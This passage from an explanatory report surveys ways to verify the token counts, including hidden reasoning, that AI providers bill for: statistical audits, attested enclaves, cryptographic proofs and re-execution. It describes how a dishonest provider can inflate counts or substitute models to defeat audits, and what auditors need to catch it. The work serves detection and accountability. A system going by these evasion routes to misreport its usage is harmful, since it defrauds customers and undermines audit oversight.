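With thresholds that should flag fewer than one honest response in 100,000, the test caught 42% to 99% of responses from a substituted model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those in 8-bit precision. Low rates are enough if the auditor sends enough requests. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and the test catches each of these with probability d, the number of audits that leaves a chance η of missing the cheating is

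$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - \alpha d)}.$$

This gives about 3,000 audits for α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, and about 30,000 if the provider cheats on only 1% of requests.

Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that reporting too many tokens is equivalent to running a different model with extra dummy steps. This is reasonable if their proof covers the token count, but they did not test false counts experimentally, which would show whether the thresholds also work for them.

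Recording the scores slowed the server by at most about 1%. The proofs ran in a protected area of an ordinary processor and took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response on GPUs. In this prototype, the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer as well as the auditor, and the provider must not be able to recognize the auditor's requests. The result applies to the provider in general, so it can't confirm the count for a particular answer.

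### Evidence that the provider does not control

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat CoIn, PALACE and the statistical audit of visible text, because all three rely on evidence the provider supplies. The paper concludes that token counts must be tied to evidence the provider doesn't control, and lists attested hardware, cryptographic proofs and re-execution by a third party as candidates.

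A protected program that counts the tokens and signs the result would be enough to check a token count for visible text. Checking a count for hidden reasoning requires evidence that covers the model's computation, because counting a list of tokens doesn't show that the model generated them.

#### Attested hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the machine's owner can't alter without being detected. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A customer who knows the hash of an approved serving program can then verify that this program generated the answer and counted the tokens.

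This method has the lowest overhead of the options for checking every answer. Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that users must instead trust the manufacturer's keys, firmware and resistance to side-channel attacks, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Someone independent also has to inspect the serving program, because the signature identifies the program but doesn't guarantee that it counts correctly.

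#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof does not require trusting a manufacturer. The provider publishes a code that fixes the model's weights, expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers, and proves that all the equations hold.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main methods used in such proofs. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up again. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a simple polynomial, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds, and a false result has almost no chance of passing all of them. For functions that are hard to write as sums, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. Proving takes a lot of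 computation, mainly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model.

The table gives reported proving times. The hardware, security levels and exact claims differ, so the table is more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems.

| System | Model | Reported time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 s per token | 2,646 |
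| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 803 s per forward pass | 0.39 |
| Attestable (company's figure) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | 111 tokens per second | 0.009 |

Karvonen and colleagues cite the first two figures and repeat an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens with zkLLM would take 18 days. That estimate counts a separate 803-second pass for each token, but according to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens at once. A finished output can go through the model in one pass, as in replay, so 2,000 tokens should take about 13 minutes.

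The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request on one GPU. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. A sequence of 16,384 tokens, enough for a 1,000-token question and a 14,000-token trace, took 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same price. A customer or auditor could afford this for a disputed answer but would struggle to afford it for every answer.

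A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the rule for stopping, so it establishes the token count. But the verifier has to know the tokens, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token after a stretch of text, and it treats a reply that the provider cut short as a complete shorter reply.

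Both systems also prove the output of an integer version of the model, which the provider would have to serve in place of the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its accuracy on MMLU exam questions is 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. As with integer replay, the provider can't later add a proof to an answer from the original model.

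Song's FlashProve-Next includes the reported usage numbers in the statement it proves. The provider keeps its normal software, and the proof covers a random sample of the computation while hiding the weights and the reasoning. By default, the proof guarantees only that at least about half of the computation and half of the generated tokens follow the rules. Raising this to 90% takes 6.6 times as many samples. Song tested the system mainly on small models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

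#### Re-execution by a third party

A third party with the model's weights, the full prompt, the hidden trace and the sampling seed can replay the answer and check how many tokens match. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

Karvonen and colleagues explain that matching activations show only that the model can process a text, not that it wrote the text. If someone other than the provider chooses the seed in advance, the tokens the model generates are almost fully determined, so text from another source would stand out.

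The main drawback is that the check requires the model's weights, the hidden context and the seed. Song notes that customers of a closed model never have these, so the provider would have to give them to an outside auditor whom the customers also trust. Using several independent auditors reduces the trust needed in each one, but gives more people access to the weights.

### A true count is not always a meaningful one

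If one of these methods confirms the 4,800 reasoning tokens in the contract example, the customer knows that the model generated a trace of that length. But the answer had settled at token 2,150, and the confirmed count would be the same if it had settled at token 50 or at the very end. The count correctly includes tokens generated after the commitment point, because they are genuine output.

CoIn's relevance test doesn't solve this problem, because it compares meanings rather than effects. A passage can be on topic without changing anything, and a dead end that looks irrelevant may have led the model to drop a wrong answer.

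Measuring how much of the trace affected the answer requires forced answers. A third party that re-executes the trace can generate them with what it already has. A provider could also prove them cryptographically, since each is another short generation. The nine cuts in the contract example total about 25,600 tokens, including the repeated prompt and text. Proving them at Sable's speed and price for a 32-billion-parameter model would take about ten minutes and cost 40 cents. If the proof also hid the trace, the customer could learn roughly where the answer settled without reading the reasoning.
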